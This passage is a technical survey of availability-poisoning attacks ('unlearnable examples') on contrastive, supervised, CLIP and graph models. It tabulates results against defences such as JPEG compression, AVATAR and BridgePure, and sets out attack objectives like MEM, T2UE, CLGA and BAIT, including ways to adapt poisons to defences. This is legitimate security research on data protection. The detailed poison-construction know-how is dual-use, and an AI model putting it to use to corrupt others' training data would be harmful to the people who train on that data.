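Greyscale has almost no effect on AUE and AAP, which is unsurprising because both attacks include greyscale when optimising the noise. It even lowers accuracy under untargeted AAP. JPEG compression, which neither attack includes, restores accuracy to about 84% in every version of both attacks. UEraser nearly eliminates the effect of TUE on supervised training, but accuracy under AUE reaches only 63.2%, or 72.8% with the stronger UEraser-Max.

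SimCLR victims, which reach 91.3% on clean data, faced a different set of defences:

| Attack, SimCLR victim | No defence (%) | Cutout (%) | Random noise (%) | Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 (%) | AVATAR (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | 52.4 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 69.1 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| Targeted AAP | 39.1 | 37.9 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 78.4 |
| Untargeted AAP | 32.3 | 31.8 | 48.0 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 77.5 |
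| Targeted adversarial | 48.4 | 49.2 | 66.4 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| TUE | 48.1 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 | 83.0 | 80.1 |

AVATAR is the best of these defences for SimCLR under all five poisons, but accuracy remains 8 to 11 points below clean accuracy. Cutout changes accuracy by less than 2 points in each case. It removes the poison only from the square it masks.

The two tables together weaken the case for switching to contrastive learning. With no defence, SimCLR is much more accurate than supervised training under AUE and targeted AAP. But a scraper who has labels can JPEG-compress the images and train a supervised classifier, which reaches 84.9% under AUE, compared with 83.1% for SimCLR with AVATAR. JPEG compression also takes much less compute than diffusion. Including defended training among the victim's candidate methods raises worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to at least 85.0%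 for AUE, and from 43.3% to at least 88.0% for targeted AAP.

### Blur and the dependence on the attack

A defence's value can depend heavily on the attack. For example, a 3-by-3 Gaussian blur raises SimCLR's accuracy by 37.6 points under targeted AAP and 46.6 points under untargeted AAP, but by only 2.9 points under sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning.

Part of the contrast could come from the probes. Wang and colleagues normally train the linear layer on poisoned images, so blur could both protect the encoder and weaken the poison's effect on the linear layer. A clean probe recovers much of the accuracy lost to AAP even without blur. But this can't explain the result for TUE, where a clean probe makes little difference and blur still adds 31.2 points. TUE also uses a contrastive loss, so noise made with a contrastive loss isn't always resistant to blur.

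The blur strength may also differ, because a 3-by-3 kernel can spread a pixel's value a little or a lot. The random-noise tests are similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues give 8/255 as the variance of their noise. Taken literally, that is a standard deviation of about 45/255, well above the weaker setting of He and colleagues. Running both attacks through the same blur code with the same probe would show how large the contrast is.

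### Filter-based poisons

Compression works well on additive noise limited to 8/255, but CUDA and Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP) filter the whole image and have no such limit. Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured how supervised victims perform under these poisons and two additive ones on CIFAR-10:

| Defence, supervised victim | Clean (%) | Error-minimising (%) | Adversarial (%) | CUDA (%) | IRP (%) |
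|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 21.9 | 10.4 |
| Cutout | 95.6 | 36.2 | 9.7 | 23.5 | 10.9 |
| Greyscale and JPEG | 82.4 | 82.1 | 81.1 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| UEraser | – | – | – | 40.6 | 26.6 |
| AVATAR | – | – | – | 55.9 | 54.8 |
| COIN | – | – | – | 71.9 | 53.3 |

Greyscale and JPEG together lower a supervised victim's accuracy on clean images by 11.5 points, but they bring its accuracy under both additive poisons to within 1.3 points of that reduced score. They have no effect on CUDA and recover only 19 points under IRP. On ImageNet-100, the same defence leaves supervised accuracy at 3.6% under CUDA and 4.1% under IRP, compared with 71.6% on clean images.

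These results fit the way the defences work. JPEG mostly discards weak, fine detail, whereas a class filter changes the picture's edges and textures. Adversarial training assumes that the poisoned image is close to the clean one, but a filtered image can be much further away. Matrix completion would probably struggle too, because a low-rank copy of a blurred image is still blurred, though nobody has reported testing this.

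COIN, a defence designed for filter-based poisons, replaces pixels with random interpolations between neighbours, which disturbs each class's filter. It is the best defence against CUDA, but AVATAR is slightly better against IRP. Even then, the victim remains about 39 points below clean accuracy.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues treat SimCLR as a separate option and don't combine it with any of these defences. SimCLR already does better than an undefended supervised victim under both filter-based poisons, so training it on images purified with AVATAR or COIN is an obvious combination to try.

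### Purification from leaked pairs

BridgePure, which Wang, Lu and colleagues revised in May 2025, assumes that the scraper can run the data owner's protection tool, which is possible if the tool is public. The scraper collects a few unprotected images of the same kind and runs them through the tool to get pairs of protected and unprotected versions. The scraper then uses these pairs to train a diffusion bridge, a model that starts from a protected image and moves towards its original in small steps. AVATAR, by contrast, starts from a noisy image and uses no information about the particular poison.

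Wang, Lu and colleagues protected 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained BridgePure on up to 4,000 pairs from a separate set. With 4,000 pairs, supervised victims reached 92.9% to 93.9% accuracy under nine attacks, compared with 94.0% on clean data. With 500 pairs, they exceeded 93% under seven of the nine. AVATAR gave 87.9% to 91.4%. D-VAE, which uses an autoencoder to separate the noise from the image and needs no clean data, gave 83.1% to 90.2%.

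They also trained a contrastive victim, SimCLR with a linear probe, on purified images that had been protected with Contrastive Poisoning, TUE and AUE. They found that limited leakage was enough to recover accuracy significantly. They show these results only in a chart and didn't test MoCo, BYOL or SimSiam.

The assumption about pairs is easier to meet for some attacks than for others. CUDA's filters, for example, depend on a seed that an owner could keep secret. Error-minimising noise is optimised over a whole dataset, so running the tool on a few extra images could produce different noise. In their main tests, Wang, Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the noise for the protected and leaked images together, which they acknowledge may give the scraper slightly more information. In a stricter test on three attacks, none of them designed to target contrastive learning, the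 noise for the leaked images came from the protected set alone, and BridgePure still restored accuracy to at least 93% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 pairs.

The pairs must also match the attack and the kind of image. A bridge trained on CIFAR-100 pairs restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to over 90% for two attacks with regular patterns, but to less than 80% for the other seven. A data owner who generates Contrastive Poisoning privately and never releases the tool is therefore much less exposed than a user of a public service.

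Work from 2026 adds little about contrastive victim models. *When Priors Backfire* tests its attack against Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and JPEG compression, using an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 as the victim in the JPEG test. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* describes generative purification as effective but limited by its need for complex models and extra data.

### Attacks prepared for matrix completion

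None of these studies optimised a poison against matrix completion. He et al. applied it to noise made with the ordinary contrastive augmentations, and the later studies of AUE, IRP and BridgePure omit it. Matrix completion's 85.6% score was therefore achieved against an attacker who didn't expect that defence.

ME-Net's test-time results are a reason for caution. The defended classifier kept 91.3% accuracy when Yang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network, but accuracy fell to 40.8% when the attacker knew both the network and the defence. That attack ran the reconstruction normally but replaced it with a simple differentiable approximation when computing gradients. A variant that confined the noise to the image's strongest patterns was less effective, leaving accuracy at 64.9%, so noise designed to survive the low-rank step may be less misleading.

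A poisoner could use the same approximation, as ME-Net's version with adversarial training already does. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the procedure, in which the training program draws a new mask and reconstructs the image at every step of the search for harmful noise. Adding this operation to the augmentations in Contrastive Poisoning would not require changing the loss, but it would add about 900 million small decompositions (3,000 updates for each of 50,000 images, with two views and three channels).

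The greyscale ablation suggests that attackers could benefit from preparing for a defence, since error-minimising noise became far more harmful to SimCLR once the attacker optimised it through greyscale. Matrix completion might be harder to prepare for because every mask is different, although Contrastive Poisoning remains effective under random crops, which also differ every time.

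## Tests under less favourable conditions for the attacker

Real scrapers could be harder to stop than the victims in these experiments, even if they use no defence. In the standard test, the attacker perturbs every image by up to 8/255 and generates the noise using the same type of network that the victim trains. The victim's encoder starts from random weights. Several studies relax these assumptions, mostly one at a time.

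### Partial poisoning

If some of the scraped images are clean, a victim's accuracy may be high because the clean images are enough on their own or because the perturbed ones are still useful. To distinguish these cases, He and colleagues also trained SimCLR on the clean images alone. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the 10,000 clean images gave 78.6% accuracy. Adding the other 40,000 with sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning lowered accuracy to 72.2%, so a victim who could identify the poisoned images would do better to discard them. Adding them with class-wise noise raised accuracy slightly, to 80.7%, whereas 40,000 more clean images would have raised it to 91.8%.

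The table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different shares of poisoned data. The clean-only and Contrastive Poisoning (CP) results come from He and colleagues, and the AUE and AAP results from Wang and colleagues:

| Share poisoned | Clean images only (%) | CP, sample-wise (%) | CP, class-wise (%) | AUE (%) | Targeted AAP (%) | Untargeted AAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 44.9 | 68.0 | 52.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
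| 95% | – | – | – | 69.7 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| 90% | 70.6 | 59.1 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 82.1 | 79.9 |
| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| 50% | 85.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 | – | – | – |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | – | – | – |
| 10% | 89.2 | 88.6 | 89.6 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 | – | – | – |

With 20% of the images poisoned sample-wise, accuracy is 88.1%, almost the same as when those images are left out of training. Partial poisoning therefore works for a data owner who only wants to give the scraper nothing useful, but an owner who wants the scraper's model to fail would need to control nearly the whole dataset. Accuracy is also averaged over ten classes, so it doesn't show how well the model recognises the protected subjects. For a private individual, a better test would be to poison all the images of one person or class and measure accuracy on that class.

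Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, a victim trained on 95% of the clean images scores 89.5%, 2.3 points below one trained on the full clean set, although going from 90% to 95% adds only 0.3 points. The clean-only baseline may also be too low when few images are left. If every victim trains for 1,000 epochs with batches of 512, one with 5,000 images makes only about a tenth as many weight updates as one with 50,000. Longer training might raise this baseline, which would make the poisoned images look more harmful.

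The harm from sample-wise noise could come partly from SimCLR's negatives. When 80% of a batch is poisoned, only about 200 of a clean view's 1,022 negatives are clean. If the encoder can recognise the noise, it can easily separate the clean view from the other 800 or so, and it learns little about the picture from them. A victim that trains on clean images alone has only clean negatives. Repeating the test with BYOL, which has no negatives, would show whether the negatives contribute to the harm.

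AUE and AAP lose much of their effect when just 5% of the training images (2,500) are clean. SimCLR's accuracy then rises from 52.4% to 69.7% under AUE and from 39.1% to 76.8% under targeted AAP. Wang and colleagues give no baseline for training on the clean images alone, but their SimCLR score on fully clean data is within half a point of He and colleagues' score, so the latter's clean-only baseline allows a rough comparison. At 90% poisoning, accuracy under targeted AAP is about 11 points above that baseline, which suggests that the perturbed images are still useful for training. Part of the recovery probably comes from the linear probe, because Wang and colleagues normally train it on the victim's own data, which now includes some clean labelled images.

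Supervised training recovers even faster. With 5% clean data, its accuracy under AUE rises from 18.9% to 75.6%, higher than SimCLR's. It also overtakes SimCLR under both versions of AAP, so a scraper who has labels and a few clean images may have no reason to use contrastive learning.

Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy under Transferable Poisoning rises sharply as soon as some of the data is clean. Generating the poison quickly helps an owner protect new images promptly, but it does not help with photographs already published without protection.

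### Smaller perturbation budgets

Wang and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is 95.5% for supervised training and 91.3% for SimCLR:

| Budget | Supervised, AUE (%) | Supervised, targeted AAP (%) | Supervised, untargeted AAP (%) | SimCLR, AUE (%) | SimCLR, targeted AAP (%) | SimCLR, untargeted AAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
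| 4/255 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 58.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 59.8 |
| 6/255 | 26.8 | 12.3 | 44.2 | 59.4 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 29.7 | 52.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 |

At 2/255, AUE lowers supervised accuracy by 61 points but SimCLR's by only 6.5. At 4/255, all three attacks lower SimCLR's accuracy by roughly half as much as they do at 8/255. An owner who uses fainter noise therefore loses protection against contrastive training before losing protection against supervised training, possibly because contrastive training uses heavier augmentations.

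### Unknown architectures and other datasets

Changing the victim's network matters much less. In these tests, the attacker made the noise on a ResNet-18, and SimCLR victims trained other networks on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The clean scores come from He and colleagues:

| Victim's network | Clean (%) | CP, sample-wise (%) | AUE (%) | Targeted AAP (%) | Transferable Poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
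| ResNet-18 | 91.8 | 44.9 | 52.4 | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 41.5 | – |
| VGG-19 | 88.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.5 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 38.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.4 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 29.8 | 37.7 |

No score is more than 5 points above the ResNet-18 score for the same attack, and several are below it. With sample-wise noise, by contrast, a victim could regain 40 points by switching from SimCLR to BYOL. The shortcut therefore seems to depend more on the training method than on the network. However, all five networks are convolutional, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

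Poisoning one dataset also lowers the encoder's accuracy on others. Encoders that He and colleagues trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 did badly on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Class-wise noise did less damage than sample-wise noise, leaving accuracy at 58.4% on STL-10 and 28.7% on CIFAR-100. Sample-wise poisoning of ImageNet-100 had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 72.5% to 59.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.0% to 67.8% on STL-10.

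### A trusted, frozen encoder

A scraper can download an encoder trained on other data and use the protected images only to adapt it to a task. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Their victim has a clean, contrastively trained encoder, keeps its weights frozen, and trains only a linear layer on labelled images that may include poisoned ones. In Contrastive Poisoning, by comparison, the attacker poisons the encoder's training data, and the linear layer's data can be clean.

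Most of their attacks add new images to the dataset instead of perturbing the existing ones, and have no 8/255 limit. The attacker knows the encoder's weights and first picks a setting ω̂ of the linear layer that classifies badly. The next step is to find poisoned images ν that balance the pull of the clean images μ:

$$\nabla_\omega \mathcal{L}(f(\mu);\hat\omega) + \nabla_\omega \mathcal{L}(f(\nu);\hat\omega) = 0$$

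Here f is the frozen encoder. If the two gradients cancel, the training loss does not push the linear layer away from the bad setting.

This attack lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 60.2% by adding 1,500 images, or 3% of CIFAR-10. The images had pixel values about 100 times the normal range and looked like noise, so a simple check would catch them. When Lu and colleagues required the images to resemble real ones, accuracy fell only to 87.2%. A version that first finds harmful feature vectors, then searches for images that produce them, lowered accuracy to 83.4%.

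They also tested error-minimising noise on every image, which is closer to the attacks on contrastive training. For the frozen encoders, they optimised the noise through the encoder itself:

| Victim on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10: clean (%) | ResNet-18, pretrained on CIFAR-10: poisoned (%) | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet: clean (%) | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet: poisoned (%) |
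|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, random starting weights | 94.8 | 19.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Pretrained, all weights trainable | 95.2 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| Pretrained and frozen, linear layer only | 89.7 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 85.2 |

The ImageNet encoder is the more realistic case because the other encoder had already trained on clean copies of the protected images. A scraper who has only perturbed CIFAR-10 images could reach 85.2% accuracy by training a single linear layer on top of the ImageNet encoder, which takes very little compute.

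Error-minimising noise may be a poor choice against a frozen encoder. It makes each image easier to classify correctly, so it probably moves the features towards the right class, and a boundary fitted to those features still works on clean images. Adversarial noise moves features towards a wrong class and could reduce the linear layer's accuracy far more, as it does under a poisoned probe. Lu and colleagues didn't test adversarial noise, so their results don't show that a frozen encoder resists every poison.

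### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

Two papers from 2026 examine victims that start from pretrained weights and then train some or all of the network on labelled poisoned images. In *When Priors Backfire*, the victim updates every layer. Of the older attacks tested there, only Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) uses a contrastive loss. When trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with TUE, a ResNet-18 reaches 10.7% accuracy from random starting weights. Starting from ImageNet weights, it reaches 82.7%, compared with 84.1% on clean data. Accuracy is still 82.7% when the noise is remade on a pretrained network.

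The benefit depends on what the encoder learned beforehand. The table gives ResNet-18 results for TUE, ordinary error-minimising noise and BAIT, the paper's own attack:

| Poisoned dataset | Pretraining data | Error-minimising (%) | TUE (%) | BAIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 16.4 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 28.3 | 49.0 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.6 | 82.3 | 20.6 |
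| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 61.8 | 82.7 | 14.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 28.8 | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 37.6 | 41.2 | 14.4 |

TUE does almost no harm when the victim has already learned from similar photographs, but it still works well when an encoder trained on objects has to learn house numbers. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a frozen ImageNet encoder. After they removed images with abnormal pixel values, a 3% poison lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 15.3 on a set of tissue scans, which look much less like ImageNet. Owners of unusual images, such as medical scans, may therefore be better protected against pretrained models than owners of everyday photographs.

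BAIT is designed to override what the pretrained model already knows. It uses one perturbation per class and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

with i and j standing for different classes. The attacker trains a pretrained network on images that carry their own class's noise. The attacker then adjusts the noise so that, for example, a cat with the "truck" perturbation is classified as a truck. A victim who trains on the result can rely on the noise whatever the picture shows. BAIT holds fine-tuned victims close to chance on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the attacker needs labels. The experiments also include no contrastive victims, so BAIT may not work against an encoder trained without labels.

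*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* tests which pretrained layers matter by freezing different parts of a ResNet-18 and training the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10. With the first two of the four blocks frozen, accuracy is 64.9% under error-minimising noise and 79.3% under autoregressive noise, compared with 18.5% and 13.9% when training from scratch. With the last two blocks frozen instead, accuracy under autoregressive noise is 12.4%.

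The paper's explanation is that early pretrained layers respond mainly to the broad, smooth patterns that dominate natural images, while most of the noise is in finer detail. In the frozen early layers, the features of clean and perturbed images have a cosine similarity above 0.98, so little of the noise gets through. An attacker who optimises the noise against the victim's exact starting weights can still hold accuracy to 28% or less, but accuracy rises to at least 45% if the victim starts from other weights.

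This account suggests that noise made for contrastive victims could be especially weak against pretrained models, because Wang and colleagues observed that such noise tends to have fine patterns. TUE's poor results on CIFAR-10 fit that prediction, but they come from a single attack. Testing AUE, AAP and Contrastive Poisoning on the same pretrained networks would be a much better check. In all the tests described here, the victim uses labels when training on the poisoned data, so another useful experiment would be to start from a public encoder and continue contrastive training on poisoned images.

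### Scale

The largest datasets in these contrastive poisoning experiments are versions of ImageNet-100. Wang and colleagues used 130,000 training images at 224 by 224 pixels and a ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. The architecture tests on CIFAR-10 include larger victim models, such as ResNet-50. The full ImageNet training set has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-100, and the face collection that He and colleagues cite as motivation has billions.

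Existing results show no clear trend as datasets get larger. Contrastive Poisoning does less damage on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, while AUE does more. Poisoning a much larger dataset would take a lot of compute, but a large platform could manage it. AUE takes 12 hours to poison ImageNet-100 on one A800 card. If that time grows in proportion to the number of images, a billion images would take about 92,000 hours on one card, or just under four days on 1,000 cards.

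### Use outside the laboratory

The evidence in these studies comes from public benchmark datasets that the researchers poisoned themselves. None of the studies reports that a data owner has used contrastive availability poisoning to protect published images, or that a scraper's model has failed because of it. In a realistic field test, researchers would publish protected photographs on ordinary websites, which often resize and recompress uploads, and collect them again with a normal scraper. They would then train on the resulting mixture of clean and protected images, starting from a public pretrained encoder.

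## Experiments on image-text and graph encoders

In the earlier experiments, the noise appeared in both views that the encoder had to match. Other contrastive methods match an image with its caption, or a graph node with an altered copy of itself. To poison these methods, the attacker has to change something other than pixels or make the noise in an image agree with its caption.

### The CLIP loss

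CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training), a method from OpenAI, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures. Take a batch of N pairs, with unit-length features u_i for the images and v_i for the captions. The loss averages two InfoNCE losses, as *Multi-Marginal Inverse Optimal Transport for Contrastive Learning Via Explicit Anchor-Positive-Negative Coupling* (2026) explains. In one, each image has to identify its caption among the N captions, and in the other, each caption has to identify its image:

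$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i^{\top}v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i^{\top}v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i^{\top}v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j^{\top}v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Pixel noise reaches only the image encoder. It can lower CLIP's contrastive loss only if it varies with the wording of the captions, so CLIP training resembles supervised learning with captions in place of labels. However, almost every caption is different, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten labels.

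### Multimodal Unlearnable Examples

*Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) argues that the variety of captions weakens image noise. With class labels, the noise can move all images of a class towards one region of feature space. Caption features are scattered, so the noise has to move each image towards a different target, and the victim model has to learn a much more complicated relation. Attacks such as CUDA don't apply because they need one pattern per class, and captions have no classes.

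Their attack, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), therefore changes the caption as well. It adds noise of up to 8/255 to the image and puts a few extra words in front of the caption, three in MEM-3 and five in MEM-5. The paper calls these words a trigger, but MEM isn't a backdoor, since it aims to make the victim do badly on ordinary pairs without the words. If I is an image, T its caption, δ the noise and t the added words, the objective is

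$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_f\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(f;\;I+\delta,\;t\oplus T\big)\Big]$$

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The attacker alternates between three updates:

1. Train a CLIP model, with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, on the altered pairs.
2. Move the noise by signed gradient steps towards a lower loss. During this step, shuffle the original captions within the batch but keep each image's own added words. The noise can then lower the loss only by matching those words.
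3. Replace the added words with others that lower the loss.

The third update needs a different technique because a word can't change by a small amount. MEM uses HotFlip, a method that estimates the effect of a swap from the gradient. If e is the vector that represents the current word and e′ represents a candidate, the estimated change in loss is

$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$$

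The attacker tries the most promising candidates on the batch and keeps the combinations with the lowest actual loss. The search starts from repeated copies of "the" or "a", and the whole procedure stops once the loss falls below 0.01.

The added words presumably differ between pairs, because words shared by every caption couldn't help match an image to its own caption. A few words are more than enough, since picking one caption out of 128 takes 7 bits and one entry from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 carries up to 15.6 bits.

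Liu, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on Flickr8K, Flickr30K and MS-COCO, which have five captions per picture and 6,000, 29,000 and 82,783 training images. The victims trained CLIP models from random weights for 32 epochs, in batches of 128. The test is retrieval instead of a linear probe: the model ranks all test captions by their similarity to a clean test image. Hit@10 measures how often a correct caption is among the first ten, and the median rank is its typical position. Stronger attacks give a lower Hit@10 and a higher median rank:

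| Training data | Flickr8K: Hit@10 (%) | Flickr8K: median rank | Flickr30K: Hit@10 (%) | Flickr30K: median rank | MS-COCO: Hit@10 (%) | MS-COCO: median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.7 | 58 | 46.5 | 12 | 65.1 | 5 |
| Error-maximising noise | 12.9 | 110 | 36.7 | 26 | 63.8 | 5 |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.8 | 117 | 9.6 | 197 | 1.7 | 1,213 |
| MEM-3 | 4.1 | 304 | 3.8 | 412 | 1.7 | 1,705 |
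| MEM-5 | 3.8 | 308 | 3.9 | 445 | 0.8 | 1,883 |
| Random guessing | 1.2 | 727 | 1.0 | 711 | 0.2 | 3,419 |

MEM is the strongest attack on all three datasets, and the results are similar for searches from captions to images. Error-maximising noise hardly affects the model trained on poisoned MS-COCO data.

The results for error-minimising noise only partly support the argument about scattered captions. Image noise alone is weak on Flickr8K, but on MS-COCO it lowers Hit@10 as far as MEM-3 does. Liu, Jia and colleagues attribute this to captions lying closer together in feature space in larger datasets. Longer training could also explain it. With the same number of epochs, the MS-COCO victim makes about 14 times as many weight updates as the Flickr8K victim, so it has more time to learn a complicated link between noise and wording. Training both victims for the same number of updates would help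 separate the two explanations.

MEM also works on other image encoders when the victim trains from scratch. With the vision transformer ViT-B/32, the median rank on Flickr30K rose from 9 to 343. The results for fine-tuning were more mixed. In a test with photographs of public figures under changed names, victims started from OpenAI's published CLIP weights. MEM-3 lowered Hit@10 from 80.7% to 6.7% for a ResNet-50 victim but only from 94.0% to 93.3% for ViT-B/32. Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that the architecture and the starting weights may both matter. The architecture can't be the whole reason, since ViT-B/32 was vulnerable when trained from scratch.

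The added words are also conspicuous. One caption about a man and two dogs in the snow begins with "conde matsu grinding". Limiting the search to words that are plausible according to the language model BERT produces "there he saw" instead, but the median rank on MS-COCO drops from 1,705 to 1,356.

### Noise generated from captions

A scraper can probably disable MEM by deleting the first few words of every caption. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *T2UE*, trained victim models on MEM's image noise with unaltered captions and found almost no protection. This is expected, because MEM's shuffling step trains the noise to match the added words and ignore the rest of the caption. An owner who can't be sure the added words will stay in the captions would do better with ordinary error-minimising noise.

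Their own attack, Text-to-Unlearnable Example (T2UE), leaves the captions alone and computes the noise without seeing the picture. The motive is privacy, since an owner without suitable hardware would otherwise have to send private photographs to an outside service for protection. A generator G receives the caption's features from a frozen CLIP text encoder, along with a random vector z, and produces noise of up to 8/255. Ma and colleagues trained it on MS-COCO by solving

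$$\min_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(I+G(f_T(T),z),\;T\big)\Big]$$

with both pretrained CLIP encoders frozen. After that, the generator needs only a caption to make noise for a new picture. One network turns every caption into noise, so similar captions should get similar noise. That would give the victim a consistent relation to learn, and it may be why the method works without access to the image.

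The table gives Hit@10 for searches from images to captions, with a ResNet-50 in the victim's CLIP model:

| Training data | Flickr8K (%) | Flickr30K (%) | Reduced MS-COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.7 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| MEM-3, image noise only | 15.9 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Targeted adversarial noise | 14.3 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
| T2UE | 11.6 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| Error-minimising noise | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

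T2UE does considerable damage, but error-minimising noise does more on every dataset. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet outperform methods that use the image. The MS-COCO result may also overstate T2UE's effectiveness, because the generator trained on pictures from the same collection.

People describe the same photograph in different ways, so Ma and colleagues repeated the test with captions written by another model. They conclude that T2UE is robust to such changes, but the evidence is thin. With the noise added, Hit@10 fell from 8.1% to 3.0% on Flickr30K but rose slightly on Flickr8K, from 5.4% to 5.6%. The low clean scores show that the victim models learned little even without the noise, so the test had little learning for the noise to prevent.

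T2UE also works against supervised models. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 10.0% with class-wise noise and to 13.8% with sample-wise noise. The captions in this test were presumably short phrases naming the class, so even the sample-wise noise would depend on the label. Ma and colleagues didn't test the noise on SimCLR or similar methods.

Both studies use far less data than real image-text training, which uses hundreds of millions of pairs or more. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that larger vision-language models such as LLaVA may resist these methods because they are trained more thoroughly and have greater capacity.

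### Choosing edges by the gradient

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a standard test graph, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,278 citations. The usual encoder, a graph convolutional network, computes each node's features by mixing the node's attributes with those of its neighbours. Graph contrastive learning makes two views of the whole graph by randomly removing edges and blanking attributes. An InfoNCE-type loss then matches each node with itself in the other view and treats all other nodes as negatives.

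Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, attack this training without using labels. Their method, Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack (CLGA), changes edges only. Let A be the adjacency matrix, whose entry for two nodes is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for an altered matrix Â that differs from A in a limited number σ of edges:

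$$\max_{\hat{A}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta^*;\hat{A}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\hat{A}\big),\qquad \|A-\hat{A}\|\le\sigma$$

CLGA approximates the solution one edge at a time:

1. Train the encoder on the current graph.
2. Draw several random pairs of views, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each view's adjacency matrix, and add up all the gradients.
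3. Find the entry with the largest gradient whose change would raise the loss. A positive gradient at a 0 means adding an edge, and a negative gradient at a 1 means deleting one.
4. Make that change, exclude the edge from later rounds, and start again.

Adding the gradients from both views removes a side effect of the random augmentation. Suppose the augmentation deletes an edge from only one view. The loss would fall if the views agreed, so the edge's entry might have a gradient of −0.6 in the view where it is missing and +0.5 in the view where it is present. The sum is only −0.1, so the edge ranks low. A missing edge with a gradient of +0.3 in both views totals +0.6 and ranks much higher. Unlike Contrastive Poisoning, CLGA doesn't differentiate through the augmentations, because some graph augmentations, such as deleting a node, have no useful gradient.

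The procedure is slow because changing 10% of Cora's edges requires training the encoder about 528 times. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could change several edges per round, but the attack would then do less damage.

The victims in their tests trained with GCA, a graph contrastive method, and fitted a logistic regression to the node features. The table shows node classification accuracy on two citation networks and a network of political blogs. Metattack uses labels, while the random-walk attack, like CLGA, doesn't:

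| Attack | Cora, 1% of edges (%) | Cora, 10% (%) | CiteSeer, 1% (%) | CiteSeer, 10% (%) | PolBlogs, 1% (%) | PolBlogs, 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk attack | 74.9 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| CLGA | 73.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 53.7 | 80.9 | 77.3 |
| Metattack | 75.9 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 29.5 | 82.1 | 80.1 |

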